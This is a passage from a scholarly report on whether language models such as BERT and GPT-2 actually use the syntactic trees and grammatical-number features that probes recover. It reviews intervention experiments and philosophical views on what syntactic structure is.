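It is less clear whether these states have the function of tracking the noun's number or the verb's. In "A number of keys are missing", the noun "number" is singular but the verb is plural. If "number" is analyzed as the head of the subject, a state that a probe reads as plural misrepresents the head noun's number but correctly represents that of the coming verb. Training rewards getting the verb right, so the state seems more likely to be about the verb's number. In most sentences the noun and verb agree,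 so erasing or correcting number there would give the same results whichever one the state tracks.

### How interventions mislead

Erasure can remove too much. Harding's definition requires only that probes become less certain, but the method used on BERT continues until linear probes do no better than guessing. The directions it removes can also encode other properties. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the erased labels back to the model and retraining the step that predicts words. Accuracy recovered fully after they erased the 12 parts of speech, but only to 74% after they erased the types of dependency link, so that second erasure had also removed other information.

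*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared this method with two more precise ones. Mean projection removes only the directions that separate the average activations of each class. For grammatical number, that is one direction, whereas Lasri and colleagues removed between 17 and 70 from nouns. LEACE is designed to make the smallest change that prevents any linear probe from reading a property. In two of the paper's three test cases, removing random directions did more damage than the older method, which would normally mean there is no evidence of use. With mean projection and LEACE, removing random directions never did more damage than targeted removal. Some negative results from the older method may therefore be artifacts of the method.

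Erasure can also remove too little. Harding notes that a non-linear probe can still recover a property after linear erasure. If later layers also extract the property non-linearly, they may still use it after the erasure, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that they never did.

An altered activation may also be unlike anything the network normally produces. Few sentences would lead to a state with no trace of singular or plural, so training does little to prepare later layers to process such a state sensibly. Harding warns that odd effects can build up over many layers and that backup mechanisms can hide a real effect. She suggests reading off a prediction after each layer, as if it were the last, to see where the intervention takes effect.

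Some researchers avoid artificial states by patching, which replaces an activation with the one the network computes for a different sentence. To test for grammatical number, they might take the activation from "The keys to the cabinet" and insert it while the network processes "The key to the cabinet". Harding objects that this assumes the inserted activation correctly represents the sentence it came from. A more selective version replaces only the part of the activation along a chosen direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this version can create an illusion.

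A simplified case shows how. Suppose an activation contains just two numbers, x and y. In ordinary sentences x is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but later layers ignore it. The other number, y, is always 0, although later layers would favour "are" if it were positive. The network gets agreement right by some other route. A researcher now patches along the diagonal direction, in which x and y increase together:

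| State | x | y | Effect on the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular sentence | −1 | 0 | None |
| Plural sentence | 1 | 0 | None |
| Singular sentence, patched along the diagonal | 0 | 1 | Favours "are" |

The diagonal values of the two sentences differ because of x, which carries the information about number but has no effect on the output. The patch also changes y, which normally carries no information, and this change shifts the output towards "are". The researcher wrongly concludes that the network stores number along the diagonal and uses it. Patching the whole activation would expose the mistake, because it would give (1, 0) and leave the verb unchanged.

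A more general difficulty arises when researchers test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, such as "find the subject, read its number, choose the verb". They map the network's activations to the algorithm's steps, and count the network as implementing the algorithm if changing an activation affects the output in the same way as changing the corresponding step. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, this test is trivial if the map can be arbitrarily complex. For example, a rule that finds the subject and a rule that finds the first noun both choose "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". With a complex enough map, the same network could pass as following either rule.

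This is Newman's objection again, and adding interventions doesn't remove it. Researchers usually answer it by allowing only linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy once non-linear maps are allowed. The restriction to linear maps has some empirical support, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported in 2025 that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model in which a variable with a causal role had a non-linear encoding. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have such encodings, so linearity can't be taken for granted. The evidence about number in BERT is fairly strong partly because the erasure was linear, so the result doesn't depend on a complex map. Random removal also had little effect, and the damage appeared where expected, in the choice of verb.

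### From one feature to a tree

Grammatical number is a single feature with two values that one activation can encode, whereas a dependency tree is a set of relations between words, which the structural probe tries to recover from the distances between their activations. Harding's definitions could partly cover a tree by treating each word's head as a property to ablate or correct in that word's activation. But this would test whether the network uses a label for the head, not whether its later layers respond to the distances.

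Distances are also harder to change one at a time. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", moving the vector for "keys" generally changes its distances to all eight other words, though only three of them are linked to it in the syntax tree. The move may also alter what the vector encodes about grammatical number.

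## Does the network use the tree that the probe finds?

A researcher can adjust all the vectors in a sentence together, rather than changing one distance at a time, until their distances fit a different tree. If the network uses the distances, its predictions should then fit the new tree too. Several teams have run experiments roughly like this, some editing relations between activations and others editing only a feature that a single activation can carry, such as whether a word is inside a relative clause. Either kind of edit is informative only if the output changes in the way the altered tree predicts.

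### Moving a sentence towards another tree

"The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling" has two readings. If she saw both of them falling, the missing verb is "were". If she saw the boy, and the dog was falling, it is "was". Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used sentences like this to test BERT-large. They trained probes on the Penn Treebank, then kept the probes fixed and changed the activations h in small steps, each roughly of the form

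h → h − η ∇L(h)

L measures how far the probe's output is from the chosen tree. The gradient ∇L points in the direction that raises L fastest, so moving the activations a small step of size η in the opposite direction lowers L. Once L stopped falling, the remaining layers processed the edited activations and predicted a word. Both trees are legitimate analyses of the sentence, so the edits never push the network towards an ungrammatical analysis.

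Across 243 sentences of this type, plural verbs were more likely after edits towards the "were" tree than after edits towards the "was" tree, at every layer from 4 to 21. Tucker and colleagues also used 60 sentences like "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran". The gap needs an adverb such as "immediately" if the vet ran, or a new subject such as "she" if the dog scratched the vet. Edits at layers 5 to 19 shifted the predictions towards words that fit the tree they were aimed at.

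These figures come from a non-linear distance probe with three layers. The ordinary linear distance probe had weaker effects in the same direction, and the depth probe had no consistent effect.

The edits changed relations between activations, and the output matched the altered tree in two constructions that call for different kinds of word. A simple marker for "plural" can't explain both results. But adjusting vectors until their distances fit a tree also changes what each vector encodes by itself. The vector at the gap might, for example, have come to indicate that its subject is a pair of nouns, and later layers might have responded to that. Tucker and colleagues did not test this explanation, though the depth probe's failure seemed to count against it, since depth is a property of one vector and distance is a relation between two.

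They also tested a version of BERT trained further to answer questions by picking out words from a text. One sentence began "The smart women and rich men who were desperate", and the question was who was desperate. The answer should start with "The smart women" if "who were desperate" describes both groups, and with "rich men" if it describes only the men. The model's answers depended more on which layer the researchers edited than on which tree they chose. The model therefore seemed not to use the tree, even though probes recovered trees from it accurately and the edited activations had the intended trees.

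### A probe can read the wrong copy

Alternatively, the activations may contain the tree twice. If later layers read one copy and the probe reads the other, an edit made through the probe changes only the copy that the network doesn't use.

In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) found signs of such duplication in BERT-base. They split each activation into two halves of 384 numbers and estimated how much each half revealed about a word's depth in the tree. The first half carried 2.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and the second 2.6, but the whole activation carried only 2.7. Without any overlap between the halves, the whole would have carried at least 4.8.

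Their remedy was the dropout probe. During training, a different random share of the numbers in each activation is blanked out in each batch. A probe that relied on one copy would often lose it, so the probe has to learn to use them all. Dropout made the probes slightly worse at parsing but made edits through them more effective. With 40% of the numbers blanked out, edits through the depth probe also changed BERT's choice of verb.

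The edits also affected the question-answering model. For "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?", edits towards each tree shifted the start of the model's answer in the expected direction. The effects were smaller for sentences with relative clauses and for "The girl saw the boy with the telescope". The earlier negative result therefore looks largely like a failure of the probes. Training the distance probe for longer had also produced a small effect, even without dropout.

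However, the new results weaken the earlier evidence that BERT uses relations. If edits to depth also work, the contrast between depth and distance no longer suggests that later layers respond to distances in particular.

Even with dropout probes, edits never shifted the probabilities of two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another by more than one percentage point on ambiguous sentences. One of these models was 99% accurate on items such as "The doctor near the actor danced", which doesn't imply that the actor danced. It seems to have learned to answer correctly without using the tree that these probes find, although it may use a form of the tree that they missed.

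Another experiment by Tucker and colleagues comes close to testing success relevance within a single network. They gave the question-answering model 288 items such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green. What was green?", where the verb shows that the answer is the keys. Moving the activations at layer 4 towards the correct tree generally improved the answers, as we would expect if a closer match helps the network do its task. A fuller test would also have moved the activations towards wrong trees, to see whether the answers got worse in proportion. The gains shrank for the largest edits made with the highest-dropout probes, perhaps because the resulting activations were unlike any the model normally computes.

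### Inside or outside a relative clause

In "The skater that the officers love ___ happy", the verb should be "is", because the gap is outside the relative clause "that the officers love". A network that treated the gap as inside the clause should prefer "are", to agree with "officers". Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) tested this prediction in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* by editing only the vector at the gap.

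They first found eight perpendicular directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. A vector's component along each direction is positive for "inside" and negative for "outside". To mark the gap as inside, they made all eight components positive and four times as large, so −0.5 became 2. To mark it as outside, they made the components negative and four times as large, so −0.5 became −2. They left the rest of the vector unchanged. They found the directions using sentences in the past tense, where most English verbs have the same form for singular and plural subjects, so the edits were unlikely to alter information about number directly.

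In BERT-base, marking the gap as inside raised the probability of the wrong verb form by up to 14 percentage points. Marking it as outside lowered that probability by at most two points, but the probability was only 8% to begin with. In sentences where BERT originally preferred the wrong form, marking the gap as outside lowered the probability by up to 16 points.

Neither edit had a significant effect when both nouns had the same number, or when the sentence had no relative clause, so the edits probably didn't just push the verb towards singular or plural. Edits along random directions didn't produce the expected pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked, though less strongly, on other types. BERT therefore appears to mark clause boundaries in partly the same way across types such as "the conspiracy that the employee welcomed" and "the conspiracy welcomed by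 the employee".

The output therefore changed as the grammar predicts, but the edit changed a yes-or-no feature of one word. A network could track that feature with a switch that turns on when a relative clause starts and off when it ends, without representing the rest of the tree. Sentences with one relative clause inside another would help test this possibility, because a single switch can't keep track of two open clauses, but Ravfogel and colleagues left them out.

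As with grammatical number, the effects of the edits depended on the layer. Probes could distinguish inside from outside at every layer of BERT-base, but edits had the expected effect only at layers 5 to 8 of 12. A researcher who picked the layer with the best probe score could easily pick one where editing the information doesn't have the expected effect.

### Partial trees in left-to-right models

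GPT models can't revise the activations of earlier words, which makes sentences like "Even though the band left the party went on" a useful test. Up to "party", the band seems to have left the party, but "went" shows that the party is the subject of a new clause. In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) ran a structural probe on GPT-2 before and after "went". At first the probe's tree joined "party" to "left". The vector for "went" was closer to "party" than the vector for "left" was, so the new spanning tree joined "party" to "went" and dropped the old link, even though the earlier vectors hadn't changed.

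A spanning tree always joins every word, so it can't show that a phrase is still waiting for its head. Eisape and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict the steps of a parser. The parser keeps a stack of partial trees, and at each step it either links the top two or moves on to the next word. One of the probes makes this choice from the structural probe's distance:

P(next word) = σ((δ − τ)/β)

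Here δ is the distance between the heads of the top two partial trees, τ is a threshold, β controls how sharply the probability changes, and σ turns any number into a probability. If the heads are far apart, the parser probably moves on without linking them. A second probe replaces the distance with a small neural network that can use any information in the two heads' activations, and a third probe uses no stack.

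Edits made using the second probe shifted the predictions of GPT-2 and the larger GPT-2 XL in the expected direction at several layers. At layer 2 of GPT-2, an edit towards the reading in which the party is the subject made matching continuations about eight times as likely. (The paper also gives this increase as 3 nats, but that would be a factor of about 20, while a factor of eight is 3 bits.) Eisape and colleagues still describe the effects as small in absolute terms. Results were harder to interpret for the control continuations, which fit both readings or neither.

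Editing GPT-2's activations through the distance-based probe did not have the expected effect. Eisape and colleagues trained the probes for these edits with dropout, which makes it less likely that the edits failed because they changed only a copy of the distances that GPT-2 doesn't use. This is some evidence that GPT-2 doesn't use the structural probe's distances, even though its activations contain them.

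The successful edits are harder to interpret because the small neural network might detect either a relation between two activations or a feature of one of them. GPT-2 assigns "went on" a higher probability after "Even though the band performed the party" than after "Even though the band left the party", because "performed" is less likely than "left" to take "the party" as its object. An edit that made "left" look like a verb without an object would therefore have much the same effect as one that removed the link between "left" and "party". Eisape and colleagues did not distinguish between these two possibilities.

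### Moving a word to another role

More detailed evidence about structure comes from GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI that is much larger than BERT. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, approximated its activations as sums of words paired with syntactic roles:

h ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Each fᵢ is a vector for a word, and each rᵢ is a vector for its role, such as "adjective modifying the subject". The operation ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives the same word a different code in each role. The matrix W and the vector b convert the sum into an activation. The researchers fitted all these quantities to the model's activations.

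They could then move a word in the structure by subtraction and addition. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the code for "polite" as a modifier of the object and added the code for it as a modifier of the subject. When asked to put the sentence into the present tense, the model should write "The polite economists stop the tourists". Edits like this produced exactly the expected sentence 98% of the time for adjectives, 89% for prepositional phrases and 96% for relative clauses. Moving a relative clause sometimes required a verb inside it to change from singular to plural, to agree with the noun the clause now described.

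McCoy and colleagues checked whether the edits merely changed word order. Consider these two edits to the adjective "popular":

| Output before the edit | Intended output after the edit |
|---|---|
| The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian | The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian |
| The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian | The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian |

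Both edits move "popular" from fifth place to eighth, but between different syntactic roles. If only word order mattered, the edit designed for one sentence should work on the other. In the present-tense task, edits for sentences with prepositional phrases always worked on the matching sentence, but at most 7% of the time on the other. The separation was less clear for relative clauses, where matched edits worked at least 98% of the time and mismatched edits up to 61%.

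McCoy and colleagues altered codes for syntactic roles, rather than distances between activations, and GPT-OSS's output followed the altered structure in detail. The codes are also spread across words. When the researchers tried to change a word's role by editing only that word's activations, accuracy dropped substantially. So GPT-OSS may use a good deal of syntactic structure without using the distances that a structural probe measures.

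These tasks explicitly require the model to manipulate grammar, so the experiment doesn't show that the same codes guide its predictions in ordinary text. The edits also covered every layer at once, so they don't show which later components respond to the codes. And syntactic roles don't best describe every activation. In seven language models, a scheme based on word order was a better fit for the activation at the full stop after a complex sentence.

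### Fillers and gaps

In "The man knows who the teacher liked", readers understand "who" as the object of "liked", although it comes before the verb. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty position after "liked" the gap. "The man knows that the teacher liked her" has no filler, so "liked" needs its own object, "her". Questions, relative clauses and several other constructions contain fillers and gaps, and many linguists think these constructions share an underlying structure.

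Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald tested whether language models also treat them alike in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure across English Filler–Gap Constructions* (2025). As Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, describe the method, they searched for a single direction a in the activations:

h′ = h + ((s − h) · a) a

Here h is the activation for one sentence, and s is the activation for a matching sentence that differs only in whether it has a filler. The edit replaces h's value along the direction a with s's value and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Boguraev and colleagues learned the direction from all but one of the constructions and tested it on the remaining one. Success suggests that the constructions share a feature. But the edit changes h along only one direction, so it can't show that the network uses a whole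 tree.

Kumon and Yanaka found that directions learned in this way transferred poorly to sentences with new words and a new template. They relied mainly on patching the outputs of individual components, which needs no training. They tested seven constructions with fillers and gaps in models from the Pythia and Gemma 3 families.

The results for the seven constructions were similar. In Pythia 1B, three attention heads in the middle layers carried much of the information from the filler to the verb, and later layers used it to predict the next word. A control task about capital cities gave a different pattern. The researchers found no shared mechanism for words such as "any" and "ever", which need a context such as a negation or a question.

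Kumon and Yanaka then multiplied the outputs of the three heads by factors between 0.8 and 1.5. Larger factors generally improved accuracy on BLiMP's filler–gap tests, except where it was already close to the maximum. Larger factors also helped with subject–verb agreement when another noun came between the subject and the verb, and they suggest that the heads may track hierarchical dependencies more generally.

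The mechanism in these experiments seems to use less information than a full syntactic tree contains. Much of what the heads pass on could be a marker that a filler's gap has not yet appeared. An attention head must compare pairs of activations to find the filler, so a relation between them probably helps determine which word it attends to. But patching or amplifying the head's output changes what the head passes on, not that relation. Testing the relation would require changing the activations that the head compares.

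### Better trees and better grammar

If networks use trees, those with more accurate trees might be expected to make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues looked for this pattern across their 32 models. They trained three kinds of syntactic probe on each model and applied them to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs. They then fitted the line

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score

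where accuracy is the share of pairs that the model passes.

| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Structural, limited to rotating and rescaling | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Finding each word's head | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means that ten more points of UUAS go with 1.3 more points of accuracy. None of the slopes was statistically significant, and they were slightly negative for subject–verb agreement and for sentences with fillers and gaps, where a tree should be especially useful.

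Only one of BLiMP's 13 categories, agreement between words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to, showed a significant relation between probe and test results, with a slope of 0.165 for the structural probe. Agarwal and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because their control probe, which is meant to ignore syntax, predicted how well models did on irregular word forms. An isolated correlation between a probe and a test can evidently arise for reasons other than syntax.

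This is good evidence that a researcher can't use a probe's score to predict which of two models has the better grammar. It is much weaker evidence about success relevance, which concerns what happens when the match changes within one system. Suppose a probe recovers 70% of the links from model A and 80% from model B, and both models score 82% on grammar. Comparing the two shows no relation between probe score and grammar. But if lowering the match by ten points cuts each model's accuracy to 74%, then both rely on their trees. The 32 models were also similar, with most structural-probe scores between about 65 and 80% and overall accuracies between about 78 and 86%, so a modest relation would be hard to detect.

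Agarwal and colleagues also tested, within each model and for each of the 67 sets, whether the probe's trees were more accurate for the pairs that the model got right. Only eight sets had a significant difference in this direction for at least five of the 32 models. This is more direct evidence about whether the models use the tree, and it counts against the idea that a model's success depends closely on how much of the tree the probe recovers. But UUAS covers every link in the tree, and a model might need only one or two of them to get a given pair right. The probes also used the layer where they did best on the treebank, and Ravfogel and colleagues' results suggest that the structure may affect the output at a different layer.

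### One sentence with two trees

A more decisive experiment could use the sentence "The woman saw the keys by the cabinet which ___ green". The clause starting with "which" can describe the keys or the cabinet, and each reading has its own tree. The researcher would adjust a model's activations until their distances fitted one tree or the other, using dropout probes and trying each layer in turn. A second version would swap the numbers of the nouns. These are the predictions if the model uses the tree:

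| Noun described | Links from gap to first noun | Links from gap to second noun | "the keys by the cabinet" | "the key by the cabinets" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | were | was |
| Second | 3 | 1 | was | were |

An edit that only marked the gap as plural would favour "were" in both versions, whereas one that changed which noun the clause describes should favour "were" in one version and "was" in the other. The researcher would also check that the edit hadn't changed the grammatical number that separate probes read from each noun.

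Passing this test would show that the model uses information about which noun the clause describes. It would not show that the model uses distances, because the vector at the gap might carry a label such as "describes the first noun". Distances depend on both ends, so the researcher could separate the two explanations by moving different vectors in the version with "keys":

| Edit | If later layers read the distance | If they read a label at the gap |
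|---|---|---|
| Move the gap's vector towards "keys" | Shift to "were" | Shift to "were" |
| Move the vector for "keys" towards the gap | Shift to "were" | No change |
| Add the change from the first edit to every word's vector | No change | Shift to "were" |

The last edit has no effect on distances because the added vector v cancels out:

‖B((hᵢ + v) − (hⱼ + v))‖² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

None of the experiments above included these comparisons. A model might also use a relation other than distance, such as the dot product that attention heads compute, which generally changes when every vector moves by the same amount. A shift towards "were" after the last edit would therefore be evidence against the use of distances, but the model might still use another relation between activations.

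To test success relevance, the researcher could replace "green" with "jingling", which fits only the keys, or "full of plates", which fits only the cabinet. As the researcher moves the distances step by step towards the first tree, the model should get steadily better at the "jingling" sentence and worse at the "full of plates" sentence.

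## Which structure would be represented, and could a model follow it without representing it?

A researcher who wants to edit a sentence's activations towards a particular tree must first decide which tree is correct. So far, this report has treated "are" as the root of "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", one link from "keys". Universal Dependencies (UD), a scheme that many probing studies use, makes "table" the root and links both "keys" and "are" to it. That puts "keys" two links from "are", while "cabinet" is three links from "are" in both trees. Distances that matched one tree exactly would therefore not match the other.

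### Two schemes for the same sentence

Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, compared UD with a variant called Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD). UD links nouns and verbs directly to one another, which makes trees for different languages look more alike. SUD gives auxiliaries and prepositions a more central place. In "The dog has chased the cat from the room", five of the nine words have different heads:

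| Word | Head in UD | Head in SUD |
|---|---|---|
| dog | chased | has |
| has | chased | (root) |
| chased | (root) | has |
| from | room | chased |
| room | chased | from |

If we ignore the direction of links, the trees share six of their eight links, so a probe that recovered the UD tree perfectly would score a UUAS of 75% against the SUD tree. The SUD tree is also taller, with its lowest word four links from the root, compared with two in the UD tree.

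Kulmizev and colleagues trained distance and depth probes on both schemes in 13 languages, using ELMo and multilingual BERT, and combined each pair of probes to get trees with directed links. On average, BERT's score was higher for UD than for SUD, by 3 points at layer 7 and by 4 points when all layers were combined in a weighted mixture. In Italian and Japanese, UD led by 10 points or more in the best layers. SUD fitted better in Basque, and neither scheme was clearly better in Finnish, Korean or Turkish.

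UD's lead may mean that BERT's activations are arranged more like UD trees, or only that structural probes do badly on tall trees. The lead was larger in languages where SUD makes the trees much taller, with a correlation of 0.82, so it isn't enough to conclude that BERT represents UD trees. Kulmizev and colleagues also trained full parsers on the two schemes, starting from BERT and adjusting its weights. These parsers found 89.9% of heads for UD and 89.6% for SUD, which is not a significant difference. This result doesn't show which explanation is right, because training the parsers changed BERT.

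### Structure that dependency trees leave out

Some linguists also draw distinctions that no dependency tree shows. In Minimalism, a research programme that Chomsky began in the 1990s, trees consist of nested phrases and can contain silent elements. "They seemed to annoy him" and "They wanted to annoy him" have the same dependency tree. But on a standard Minimalist analysis, "wanted" takes a larger clause than "seemed" does, with an extra layer of structure and a silent subject for "annoy".

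Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, used such pairs to test whether structural probes pick up more than they were trained to find. The probes learned from the Penn Treebank as usual. Kennedy then applied them to 33,120 sentences in eight models, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters. These are the average distances where the probe had parsed the relevant words correctly:

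| Pair of words | Links in the dependency tree | Verbs like "wanted" | Verbs like "seemed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| they, annoy | 2 | 2.04 | 1.82 |
| they, him | 3 | 2.98 | 2.76 |
| they, to | 3 | 2.86 | 2.74 |
| annoy, him | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The extra layer lies between "they" and the other words, so it should lengthen the first three distances and not change the last. The overall results fit this pattern. But when Kennedy analysed the eight models separately, the difference for "they" and "to" was significant in only two of them. Kennedy knows of no theory of syntax that predicts this exception.

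The two kinds of verb also differ in meaning. "Want" in the second sentence gives its subject an extra role, that of wanting something, and "seem" in the first does not. Kennedy accepts that this role could explain the longer distances, but replies that one shouldn't expect to separate syntax entirely from meaning. That may be right, but if the distances reflect who wants something, they aren't evidence that the model has an extra layer in its tree.

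A companion study, Kennedy's *Evidence of Hierarchically-Complex Syntactic Structure Within BERT's Word Representations*, used questions such as "What did she think he ate?" and reports that larger embedded clauses go with longer probe distances between "what" and the last verb. The evidence here is weaker. The probe linked those two words correctly in only 4,034 of 18,252 questions, and the fitted model's main effect for infinitival clauses is negative, meaning shorter probe distances. Only the interaction between infinitival clauses and word distance is positive.

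### Phases

Chen and Chin compared three kinds of question in their 13 models:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

Chen and Chin found a short distance between "he" and "ate" in the third question, and a longer distance between "him" and "eat" in the second than in the first. The differences were modest, about 5 to 20% of the distance in the first question. Chen and Chin explain them by phases, which in Minimalism are stretches of a sentence that the grammar completes as units. On their account, "he" and "ate" are closer because they belong to a clause that forms a phase. In the second question, a phase boundary separates "him" from "eat", and no clause-sized phase contains them both. The third type of question still had a shorter distance than the second in a control that used "expect" in both.

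A simpler explanation may be that the probes learned the short distance between "he" and "ate" from the UD treebank on which Chen and Chin trained them. The UD guidelines make "him" the object of "expect" in "expect him to eat", which puts it two links from "eat", while "he" is only one link from "ate". Kennedy's dependency diagrams agree, and treat "see him eat" the same way. The extra word "to" could account for the rest of the difference. Chen and Chin mention the analysis of "him" as an object, but they rely on an automatic parser, which gave the two words a constant distance in 98.8% of items. Its output doesn't show how the treebank treats such sentences.

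Their intervention is harder to explain away. They ran a model on "What did she expect him to eat?" and, without changing the words, replaced the activation at "expect" with one from a verb like "think". If this makes the model treat the clause as finite, the phase account predicts that "what" and "him" will move apart while "him" and "eat" move closer together. The reverse swap should have the reverse effects. All four changes went as predicted in 8 of the 13 models, and swaps between verbs of the same type had no consistent effect.

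The UD analysis correctly predicts that "him" and "eat" will move closer together, but it wrongly predicts the same for "what" and "him", which are three links apart in the infinitival question and two in the finite one. So the activations seem to carry some information about clauses beyond the treebank's distances. That information need not be about phases, since a marker for finite clauses might have similar effects. Chen and Chin's experiment measured later activations, not the words the models predicted, so it doesn't show whether the models' behaviour depends on this information.

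### Several structures, one, or no fact of the matter

Probes could succeed with both UD and SUD even if the network doesn't represent both trees, because the two trees contain much the same information. Kulmizev and colleagues used SUD treebanks that other researchers had converted from UD. Activations that encode one tree and the parts of speech nearly encode the other tree too. Two probes with different matrices B could therefore fit both sets of distances using the same activations, even if the network used only one set or neither.

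Evidence that the network represents both structures would have to come from edits that change one without the other. Agreement would be a good test because in "The dog has chased the cat", SUD directly links "dog" to "has", the verb that agrees with it, and UD does not. A researcher could try to change the distances measured with the SUD matrix while preserving those measured with the UD matrix, and then do the reverse. If only the first edit affected agreement, and only the second affected some other choice of words, the network would plausibly have both structures.

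Otherwise, the network may have one structure that both schemes describe. In that case, there may be no fact about whether it treats "has" or "chased" as the root, just as the height of the mercury in an unmarked thermometer represents the temperature but not specifically in degrees Celsius or Fahrenheit.

This kind of indeterminacy would still leave much settled, including the difference between the two readings of "She saw the man with the telescope". UD gives the sentence two trees, linking "telescope" to either "saw" or "man". SUD also gives it two, but links "with" to one of those words instead. Experiments that edit activations from one reading to the other therefore depend less on the choice of scheme than a UUAS does. The disagreement with Minimalism goes deeper because a silent subject adds an element to the structure, rather than just linking the same words differently.

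### What is a tree true of?

A network can misrepresent a sentence's tree only if something makes one tree the correct one. Dependency links can't be heard in speech, and philosophers disagree about what linguists are describing when they draw them.

Michael Devitt argues in *Ignorance of Language* (2006) that grammars describe a linguistic reality outside the head, made up of the sentences that people produce. He compares language to the dance a honeybee uses to show other bees where food is. A theory of the dance's code describes the dance, not what happens inside the bee. Sentences have their syntax partly because of speakers' minds and conventions, much as banknotes have value because of people, but the syntax is still a property of the sentences. On this view, a network is wrong if it represents a sentence as having a structure that the sentence lacks. The view suits probing well, because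 the structure to be represented belongs to the text that the network reads.

Chomsky holds that linguistics studies a faculty of the human mind. He calls an individual's state of this faculty an I-language, and holds that a grammar describes that state. A network has no human language faculty, but one could still apply the idea in two ways. First, one could call the network's tree wrong when it differs from the structure that English speakers' minds assign. The network would then be representing a state of other people's minds, which it can track only through what they write. Second, one could say that the network has an I-language of its own. But an I-language determines which structures its sentences have, so it can't be wrong about them. The network could make errors only in using its I-language, as a speaker does when losing track of a long sentence.

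Some of Chomsky's defenders deny that networks have any underlying competence apart from their error-prone performance. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, reply that one can distinguish the two in networks as well, for instance by treating the knowledge in a network's activations as competence and a linear decoder's extraction of it as performance. This approach risks counting everything decodable as competence, whether or not the network uses it.

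In *Representation of Language* (2020), Georges Rey defends Chomskyan linguistics but argues, against Chomsky, that the mental states it describes are about something. He thinks they represent words, phrases and sentences that, strictly speaking, don't exist. He compares these to the Kanizsa triangle, a bright triangle that people see between three notched discs although nobody has drawn it. In his view, speech works because speakers and hearers share the illusion. If he is right, a network might also represent a tree that doesn't exist, and it would be wrong only if its tree differed from the one speakers represent.

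Rey's view is hard to combine with structural representation, because a tree that doesn't exist has no parts or relations for activations to match. Platonists about language, who hold that languages are abstract objects, might choose an abstract tree as the target. But every possible tree exists as an abstract object, so something else would have to determine which one belongs to a given sentence. Speakers' mental states could do that, but then those states might as well be the target.

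In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt avoid saying what a language is, and point out that people measured temperature precisely long before they knew what it was. They argue that language models capture some of the "modal structure" of language, meaning roughly regularities that support predictions about new cases. They connect this with Daniel Dennett's idea of real patterns. For Dennett, a pattern in some data is real if it lets us describe the data more compactly than by listing them. Futrell and Mahowald say that linguistic competence is a real pattern in this sense.

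If trees are real patterns, UD and SUD may both describe real ones. Ladyman and Nefdt accept that one system can have several good models, and that some features of a model may represent nothing. The choice of root could be such a feature. A network would then be wrong if it missed a regularity that any good scheme captures, such as the agreement between "keys" and "are", but not merely because it departed from a particular scheme. But Ladyman and Nefdt discuss language models as tools for scientists, so their argument doesn't show that an activation has a tree as its target for the network itself.

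These views also differ on whether a treebank can be wrong. On Devitt's, Chomsky's and Rey's views, there may be a correct analysis that linguists haven't found, so a probe trained on a flawed treebank would give a network a lower score for representing the correct structure. On a view based on real patterns, one annotation scheme can be less useful than another without being false.

### Following a rule without representing it

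A network might also write grammatically without representing the rules of grammar. Devitt distinguishes between rules that a system represents and rules that it merely embodies. When the units wheel of a mechanical adding machine passes nine, a gear moves the tens wheel on by one. The rule for carrying describes what the machine does, but no part of the machine represents the rule. Devitt finds no significant evidence that speakers represent the rules of their language. Their minds need only work in accordance with those rules.

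Devitt also separates the rules that describe sentences from the rules people use to produce them. "The verb agrees with its subject" describes English sentences. The process that picks the verb might follow a different rule, such as "keep track of whether a plural noun still lacks its verb".

Edward Stabler challenged the idea that people represent grammars in *How Are Grammars Represented?* (1983). A computer can store a grammar in memory and read it while analysing a sentence, as it reads a program. But an engineer could wire a device to give the same analyses without storing any rules. Stabler argued that people haven't been shown to be like the programmed computer rather than the wired device by the usual evidence from comprehension, the form of grammatical rules and how children learn language.

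A language model resembles the wired device. The computer that runs it reads its weights, but as numbers to multiply by, not as statements about verbs. A chatbot can state the rule for agreement when asked, but this doesn't show that the statement guides its choice of "are". People follow the rule for years before they can state it, if they ever can.

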